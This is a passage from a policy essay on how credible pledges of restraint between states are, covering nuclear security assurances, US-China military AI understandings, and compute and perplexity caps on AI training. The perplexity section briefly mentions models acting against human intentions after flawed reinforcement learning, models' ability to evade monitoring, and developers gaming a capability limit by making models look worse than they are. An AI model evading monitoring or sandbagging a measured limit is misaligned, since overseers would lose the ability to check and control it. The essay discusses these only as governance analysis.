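The record on threats is worse. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Iraq, a non-nuclear member of the treaty, of the "strongest possible response" if it used chemical or biological weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, later wrote that he had deliberately let the Iraqis think this might mean nuclear retaliation, although Bush had already decided against it.

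Russia has made its threats more openly. As the invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto special alert. On 21 September he said that if Russia's territorial integrity was threatened, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us", and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four more Ukrainian regions Russian territory, so the threat now appeared to cover land that Ukraine was fighting to recover.

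These threats did not break Russia's 1995 declaration, because it covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Only China's declaration that year also ruled out threats. Ukraine has a stronger complaint under the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia committed not to threaten force of any kind against Ukraine's territorial integrity or independence.

Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 is harder to reconcile with its 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". The new one allows it when such an attack on Russia or Belarus creates "a critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity", and it makes no exception for an attacker covered by the 1995 promise.

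The doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by both. This resembles the 1995 exception, but "support" is a looser test than "association or alliance". Ukraine has struck Russian territory with American and British missiles, and its troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Moscow could argue that the exception already applies, and that it could therefore use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine without breaking its assurance. It would have to ignore that Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian invasion, but the wording of the exception does not depend on who started the war.

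### What the 2026 review conference did

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it, and states without nuclear weapons use these meetings to ask for better assurances. According to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, the lack of such assurances was one of the issues in dispute that prevented agreement at the fourth conference, in 1990. Before the 2026 conference, the European Leadership Network (2026) again recommended codifying the assurances.

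The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without adopting anything on the subject. An early draft called on states to adopt no-first-use policies. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that the United States and Russia opposed the paragraph, while China was open to changing its wording. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that by the fourth revision the call was gone and the conference president had removed or weakened the stronger language on legally binding assurances. The weakened text also failed, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement.

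Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, though they disagreed on much else. If they never expect to want to launch a nuclear strike on a non-nuclear state, they would seem to lose little by making a binding promise. Their reluctance suggests that they value keeping the option, or at least the uncertainty about it.

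The drafts also lost a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. In autumn 2025 a UN General Assembly committee had voted 118 to 9 to adopt a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. These votes suggest that a binding version of even this modest AI pledge would be difficult to get, although a government may oppose a resolution for its details while accepting its aim.

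### Would they have held back anyway?

The nuclear powers had avoided using nuclear weapons for 33 years before most of them gave negative security assurances in 1978. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, although it had given no such assurance. Nuclear powers have also not used them against states that the later assurances did not cover. In 1982, British warships sailing to fight Argentina over the Falkland Islands carried nuclear depth charges. Argentina had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had no assurance from Britain. It sank several British ships, but Britain still fought a conventional war.

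Since making the promise, nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against the states it covers or the states it leaves out. The promise would look effective if they had used them only against the states it leaves out. The record of non-use therefore can't show how much effect the promise has, but it doesn't prove that the promise has none, since it might matter in a future crisis.

There are at least three other explanations. One is deterrence, which can protect a state without nuclear weapons if it has a nuclear-armed friend. An American nuclear strike on North Vietnam would have risked a response from the Soviet Union or China. Another is the nuclear taboo, the belief that using these weapons is unthinkable for a civilised state. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces how American leaders came to see nuclear use as unacceptable even where it might have had military advantages.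 But public support for the taboo may be weak. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city to avoid heavy American losses in a ground war.

The most mundane explanation for non-use is that nuclear powers have seldom had a good reason to use their nuclear weapons. They could usually do what they wanted with conventional weapons, and a nuclear explosion would have ruined territory they hoped to hold or alienated countries whose support they needed.

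Russia's setbacks in autumn 2022 were a more serious test, because they gave it a real temptation to use nuclear weapons. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. The United States warned of "catastrophic consequences", and China's President Xi publicly opposed nuclear use and threats. Putin said in October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. All three explanations could account for Russia's restraint, and Putin did not cite Russia's promise as a reason. Still, Lavrov bases his claim that Russia has honoured the Budapest Memorandum on its not having attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, so Moscow apparently sees some value in being able to make that claim.

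### Compliance with an easy promise

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about how to read such records. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally keep their agreements because they negotiate them to suit their own interests, save effort by following settled rules instead of weighing each decision afresh, and feel some obligation to do what they have agreed. They attributed most failures to comply to ambiguous text, a lack of means, or the time it takes for circumstances to change. On this view, punishment matters less than clear rules, open reporting and help for states that struggle to comply.

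George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought this might be because most agreements required little of states. They defined an agreement's "depth" as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, deeper tariff cuts increase what a state can gain by cheating, so other states must threaten heavier punishment to sustain the cuts. High compliance with shallow, unenforced agreements therefore does not show that deep agreements can work without enforcement.

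Chayes and Chayes had already partly answered this. Negotiation can change what governments think their interests are, so a state may have changed its position considerably by the time it signs a promise that looks shallow. This is plausible for a treaty that officials spend years negotiating, but less so for the declarations of 1978, in which most of the nuclear powers made exceptions for the wars they expected to fight.

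Downs and his colleagues make the stronger argument about these assurances. The powers promised not to do something they had no plans to do, and kept the promise. They have been less restrained about threats, which are easier to make than attacks and often useful. But a shallow promise may still be useful. If a state wrongly fears an attack, an accurate statement of its rival's intentions could reassure it if it has some other reason to believe the statement.

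AI pledges could produce an equally misleading record. Suppose a state promises never to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, and its generals never wanted one to. After twenty years of perfect compliance, its rivals would have learned little about whether it would respect a limit on training compute that left it behind them.

### Whether China's arsenal backs up its pledge

A state's forces can provide evidence for its pledge that words cannot. For decades China kept a small arsenal, stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, and relied on liquid-fuelled missiles that took a long time to prepare. It could not have destroyed American or Soviet nuclear forces in a first strike, and trying would have invited its own destruction. A rival might also have noticed its preparations. The Soviet Union's forces gave its 1982 pledge no such support. They were large and ready to launch,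 and East German military records that became available after reunification described Warsaw Pact exercises involving early nuclear strikes.

This posture made China's pledge more believable to other nuclear powers, but it did much less to reassure states without nuclear weapons. When China invaded Vietnam in 1979, even a small arsenal could have destroyed Vietnamese cities. The Vietnamese had to rely on China's word, its fear of the Soviet Union or its lack of a reason to use nuclear weapons.

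China has since changed its forces considerably. The Pentagon estimated that it had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has built about 300 new missile silos and is developing the ability to launch while an enemy's missiles are still on their way. The United Nations reports that the European Union's representative complained of China's "opaque nuclear build-up" at the 2026 conference. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation criticised it too, and that China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said his country had "no interest" in the talks Washington was proposing.

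A larger arsenal does not break China's no-first-use pledge. A state that intends only to retaliate still needs enough weapons to survive a first strike, and American missile defences and precision weapons give China a reason to want more. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have far fewer than the United States or Russia and could not expect to disarm either. Launching on warning is also compatible with the pledge if the warning is correct, but after a false alarm China could use nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

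But the pledge is less believable than it was. China once stored its warheads separately and its missiles were slow to launch, so observers could see that a surprise attack would be difficult. Now that evidence is disappearing as China puts more warheads on missiles that are ready to fire, so observers have to rely more on what they think its leaders intend. China's proposed no-first-use treaty would make the pledge binding, but China could still launch just as quickly.

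## State exactly what is promised

China's no-first-use pledge is at least well drafted. If China used a nuclear weapon before anyone else had, every government would know it had broken its word. Violations of most AI pledges that states have made so far would be harder to identify.

Anyone who drafts or judges a pledge should therefore begin by writing out whom it binds, what they must do or not do, above what threshold, with what exceptions and for how long. If the text leaves any of these points open, the promiser can later interpret it to suit itself, and the main AI pledges between states leave many of them open.

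| Pledge | Who makes it | What they promise | Threshold and exceptions | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | To oversee and test military AI and be able to switch it off | "Appropriate" measures, as each state judges | Not stated |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The American and Chinese presidents | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None stated | Not stated |
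| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The American and Chinese governments | To discuss AI and set up a channel for incidents | "Incident" has no definition | Not stated, beyond a date for the next exchange |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | The two presidents, by the American account | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Possibly only "major" actions | Not stated |
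| "Manchester Compact", planned for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | No text yet | No text yet |

The missing durations matter because presidents made several of these promises personally. Joe Biden left office two months after making his, and it is unclear from the text whether the promise binds his successors.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

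When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published the statement, and China's official summary included the same point, so neither government can easily deny it. It covers one decision and makes no exception, even for self-defence.

But affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it, and neither government defined human control. Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite data, reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide approves it. Even though all the president's information about the attack came from the system, a human made the decision, so this complies with the statement.

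An earlier American text came closer to covering this case. The first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from February 2023, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States dropped that passage before other states endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

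The rest is a list of good practices: states should train their personnel, give each system a well-defined purpose, test it, and be able to deactivate it if it misbehaves. The word "appropriate" appears throughout, and each state decides what it means. Most of the declaration does not commit states to restraint, because a state can follow every line and still build any weapon that international law already allows.

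### One agreement in two versions

The decision to hold the US-China dialogue came during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, two years after the last official AI talks, in Geneva (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

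When Xi visited Washington in September, each government published an account of what they had agreed. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House beside China's State Council, and the two texts match almost word for word. In the American text, the countries "established" a dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they "agree on the establishment" of one, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

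The texts also name the technology differently. The American version uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese version uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless in a promise to talk but could be serious in a promise not to build something. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a state could claim that nothing it had built yet qualified.

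A more immediate problem is that the word "incident" is vague. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If thieves stole the weights of an American model, or an AI agent in a Chinese laboratory attacked computers abroad, either government could stay silent without breaking the agreement.

China also sees its dialogue with the United States as a small part of a larger programme. A reporter suggested to the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the dialogue reflected the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and early warning. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to continue the dialogue.

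### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the public account of their understanding on military AI on television the next day. AsiaOne quotes him giving two versions. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

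These are different promises. If humans must be involved in any military decision, neither navy could let shipboard guns such as the American Phalanx fire automatically at incoming missiles, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement. If the promise covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could order a campaign and leave an AI system to choose every target. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and he did not describe the "other safeguards" that AsiaOne says the agreement requires. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

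Bessent did not cite a written text. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention military decisions. It does say that they agreed on an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The plan also appears in the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

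These accounts therefore do not show that a written text exists or that China has confirmed the understanding. Bessent may still be right, because official summaries often omit things leaders discussed, and China could confirm the point separately or in the action plan. But anyone who wanted to hold China to the understanding on this evidence would be relying on an American official's interview. The 2024 statement was narrower, but it did not raise these doubts.

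Both governments could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing the same one-sentence promise, such as "Until 2032, neither state will use an AI system to attack a target unless a human commander has approved that target, except to intercept incoming missiles, shells or aircraft." Their generals would object to parts of it and would need to decide whether approving a whole class of targets is enough, and it would be better to settle these disputes before signing than after a strike.

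In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a similar agreement among a larger group of states, called the Manchester Compact. Of the compact's four planned subjects, only human oversight looks like a possible restraint commitment, since the others concern disclosure, checking and spreading the benefits. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia, so a vague text will probably be the easiest to agree on.

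### A compute cap loosens every year

A promise to limit how powerful AI systems become needs a number. Training compute is the usual choice, but outsiders have been poor judges of how much the leading models need. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. A cap of 10²⁶ operations, which a diplomat might have thought strict, would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

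backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because clusters too small for anyone to watch may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. The post also reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. A cap has to settle that point explicitly. Otherwise a state could keep the first stage under the limit and use as much compute as it liked in the second.

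Even a well-chosen cap allows more capable systems as methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a cap that starts at *C* must fall to *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years to hold capability constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts *g* at about six. The table shows the results for a starting cap of 10²⁶ operations. The last column assumes Nvidia H100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of their peak speed.

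| Years after signing | Cap needed to hold capability | What a fixed cap of 10²⁶ would be worth in year-0 compute | Chips needed to reach the falling cap in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 130 |

At this rate the cap has to halve about every four and a half months to stay equally restrictive. By the third year it would be close to the 3 × 10²³ operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Many companies and universities could assemble the 130 chips needed for a training run of that size, so the cap becomes steadily harder to check as it falls.

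Negotiators would also have to agree on *g*. With the same starting cap, Barnett's range of 3 to 60 puts the limit after two years anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ down to 2.8 × 10²². Two governments could agree to hold capability constant and still differ by a factor of 400 on the limit.

States could review the cap every six months instead of predicting the rate, but they would then have to decide what happens when they disagree. If the cap stays where it is until everyone agrees to lower it, a state that wants a looser limit can get its way by stalling. If the cap falls on schedule unless everyone agrees to keep it, the more cautious states have that advantage.

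### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting something closer to what a model can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads text in small chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

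loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. His proposal addresses companies, but states could write the same limits into a pledge and impose them on their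 firms. The milestone would determine how long the promise lasts, provided the parties agreed on who decides when it has been met.

Such a limit is very attractive because more efficient pretraining does not weaken it. A better method lets a developer reach the limit with fewer chips but does not change the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one commentator who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

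Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit on pretraining set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

This is also Kaplan's first objection. iFeng's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the figures behind it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

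Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. Developers normally want their models to score well, but under this limit they would want a model to look worse at prediction than it is, and Kaplan thinks they could do this with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might not be able to tell whether a new training objective was meant to evade the limit or to improve the model.

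Honest developers can also get different scores for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but the second splits it into 30 percent more tokens, the first might have a loss of 0.70 per token and the second 0.54. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

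A limit on pretraining alone might also increase the risk. Kaplan argues that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These quantities are more directly related to the danger, but rival governments would find it harder to agree on how to measure them.

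Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They worry that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, so anyone who abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They also note that Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

The pace of change leaves little room for error in either measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

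For a pledge between states, a compute cap that falls by default is probably the better choice for now, with perplexity and capability tests informing how fast it falls. Governments can count chips, so even a somewhat inaccurate cap gives the other side more evidence of compliance than a better measure that only the developer can calculate.

### Leaving it vague on purpose

Governments often choose vague wording because they could not agree on precise wording. The negotiators in Budapest left the memorandum's legal status open for this reason, and the political declaration on military AI would surely have fewer endorsements if it specified how much testing was "appropriate". A principle such as human control may also outlast a list of forbidden systems, which could be obsolete within two years.

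The United States made a restraint commitment to China in a joint communiqué of August 1982. It said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, leading "over a period of time, to a final resolution". The wording gave no date for that resolution, and it let the two governments set aside a quarrel that had threatened their new diplomatic relations.

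In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China protested that this violated the communiqué, while Bush said the United States was keeping its commitments. The ceiling on quality gave China a strong argument, since the F-16 was much better than the fighters Taiwan had been buying around 1980. The promise of gradual reduction was far less useful to China because it set no deadline.

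A vague AI pledge would make violations hard to prove. If China let an AI system choose targets during a campaign that a general had ordered, the United States could not show that this broke the Shenzhen understanding, and other governments would have little reason to think worse of China. The two sides may also interpret the same words differently in good faith, so that one feels cheated by conduct the other thought was still allowed.

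How much precision matters depends on what the recipient does in return. A vague promise is good enough to start talks, and may be all that two suspicious governments can manage at first, but it is a bad reason to slow an AI programme or stop watching a rival's data centres. If the parties cannot agree on a full text, they could still define one forbidden act that both would recognise, such as letting a machine order a nuclear launch, and leave the rest as a statement of principle.

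## Work out when breaking the promise would pay

Once the text makes clear what would break the promise, the government receiving it can ask when the other side would gain most from breaking it. That is usually years after signing. A state roughly level with its rivals in AI gives up nothing today by promising never to destroy them, and it may sign sincerely. The promise starts to constrain it only if it pulls far ahead, and by then it may have different leaders and less need of other countries' goodwill. Its willingness to sign is weak evidence of how it would behave once ahead.

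### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of the answer is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to bind itself to the settlement because it would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a good sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can believe the other's promise, and they cannot build trust through repeated dealings because the first betrayal may be fatal.

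The same problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival to keep it from growing stronger. Suppose a state is weak now but will be strong next year. It would like to promise moderation so that nobody attacks it in the meantime. But once it is strong it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way. The rival may therefore prefer to fight now. Fearon stresses that the rival fears "the peace it will have to accept" and need not expect an invasion later.

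German leaders had this fear about Russia in 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it alone caused the First World War.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in power has to be. In one version of the model, two states share something valuable year after year, and either can fight for all of it, but a war destroys a fraction *d* of its value. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better by fighting at once when

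Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state will fight when it expects its rival's chance of victory to rise by more than 25 percentage points. No shift is large enough to make it fight if a war would destroy half or more. The speed of the shift also matters, because a rival that rises slowly can keep making enough concessions to prevent a war.

That is some comfort to nuclear powers, for whom war would be ruinous. But in Powell's model, the stronger side has a reason to leave its rival something because it would also suffer heavily in a war. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could fight at almost no risk to itself, so that reason would disappear.

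In Fearon's and Powell's arguments, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and what they want never changes. Two governments could therefore understand each other perfectly and both dislike war, yet still have no reason to believe each other's promises.

### A game with two states

Patell and Guest adapt these models to AI and add uncertainty about motives. State A may gain a decisive advantage over state B, which does not know whether A is restrained or aggressive. If A is restrained, it would gain nothing by using the advantage against B. A makes its promise, and B then decides whether to attack before A gets the advantage. If B waits, A gets the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

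| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | −*c* | −*c* |
| B waits and A exploits its advantage | V_D if A is aggressive, 0 if restrained | −V_B |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 |

Here *c* is the cost of a preventive war, V_D is what an aggressive A gains from exploiting its advantage, and V_B is what B loses if A does so. V_B is larger than *c*, since otherwise B would never consider attacking.

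The way to solve the game is to start from the last move. An aggressive A will exploit its advantage because V_D is greater than zero, and a bare promise does nothing to reduce that gain. B can work this out in advance. If *p* is the chance that A will be aggressive when the time comes, waiting costs B an average of *p* × V_B, while attacking costs it *c*. B therefore waits only if

*p* ≤ *c* / V_B

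Suppose B would lose 10 units of value in a war and 100 if A dominated it. B can then accept up to a 10 percent chance that A will be aggressive. If A is certainly restrained today, but each year brings a 3 percent chance that it turns aggressive for good, the chance that A is aggressive reaches 8.7 percent after three years and 11.5 percent after four. B should therefore wait if it expects A to gain its advantage in three years, and attack if it expects this to take four.

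In the game, B is more willing to attack when the danger is further off because it has only one chance to decide. A real government could wait a year, see who was in power, and decide again, so it has more reason to wait than B does, provided an attack would still work later.

But few governments would start out certain of a rival's restraint. If B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A's present leaders are hiding aggressive aims, the total already reaches 10.6 percent after two years.

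B's tolerance also depends on how much it would lose by stopping A itself. If B could stop A's AI programme with a cyberattack at a loss of only 1, it would accept no more than a 1 percent chance of aggression, so even a single year at 3 percent would be too much. Preventing sabotage may therefore require a much stronger promise than preventing a war.

### What can change after the signing

The stronger A becomes, the more it can gain from exploiting its strength and the less other states can do to hurt it. Patell and Guest argue that A's conduct today may be poor evidence of what it would do once it is much stronger, because today other states can still hold it in check. Financial penalties may also deter A less, since a sum that looks enormous now could look trivial if AI made A's economy many times larger.

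A type shift, in which new people take office or the same people come to want different things, raises *p*. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals may assume the worst about a state nearing a decisive advantage, because no official has ever held that much power and the prospect of dominance could make leaders more aggressive. The yearly risk would then rise as the state neared that advantage, so a constant 3 percent would be too low.

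These changes call for different precautions. Regular talks, or a requirement that each new government renew the pledge, would help B notice a type shift. They would help much less with a power shift, since A could renew its promise every year until it no longer needed to. To guard against a power shift, A would have to limit its own strength or arrange to lose something large if it broke its word.

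### The test moratorium of 1958–61

During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years on the basis of public announcements. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how the halt began and ended. The three countries had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and fear of fallout had spread around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

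The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping nuclear tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests, though not the smallest underground ones. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

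The powers extended the halt as the talks continued. In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended theirs to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, as Time reported. When the American extension ran out, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

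Military leaders in both Washington and Moscow wanted to resume nuclear testing. Hopes of a treaty faded after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and by the summer of 1961 the two sides were in crisis over West Berlin. On 8 August McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, asked for a standby plan for new tests, according to a document list in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*. The Soviet Union was first to resume, announcing its decision at the end of the month, citing the international crisis, and testing on 1 September. In statements reproduced by The American Presidency Project, the White House called the crisis a pretext and complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning".

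The Soviet Union carried out about 50 tests within months, so it must have prepared while its diplomats were still negotiating. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in many respects, according to Time's *The Atom*. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. Breaking the moratorium first had given the Soviet Union a head start of more than half a year in atmospheric testing. Kennedy then said that any new agreement would need inspections to detect preparations for tests as well as the tests.

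Nikita Khrushchev led the Soviet Union throughout, but the Berlin crisis had made new weapons more valuable to him, and the stalled talks gave him less reason to hold back. He may also have thought that the Americans were about to resume testing anyway. A promise not to train large AI models would have the same weakness as the nuclear testing moratorium if a state could build the data centres, prepare the training run and start it on the day it renounced the promise.

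### The test moratoria now

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but went on testing underground. The present halt covers underground tests too. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty has 188 signatories but is not in force, because nine of the states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. The American halt has lasted through six changes of president.

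The United States has less reason to resume nuclear testing now than the Soviet Union had in 1961. The Soviet Union was behind then, and could hope to gain even if the Americans followed. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests, so it has the least to learn from new ones. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow if it resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up.

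But the halt is under more strain than it has been for decades. On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered preparations for testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A week later President Putin said that Russia would respond if the United States or another party to the treaty tested. The Russian foreign ministry now calls Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to Vesti's *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In mid-November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that tests might resume somewhere in the world, Moscow 24 (2026) reported.

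The United States also accuses Russia and China of very small nuclear tests, including one at China's Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data on that event as inconclusive and says no state is openly violating the treaty. The US nuclear weapons agency set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A state that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat itself, even if the suspicion is wrong.

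### The Iran nuclear deal

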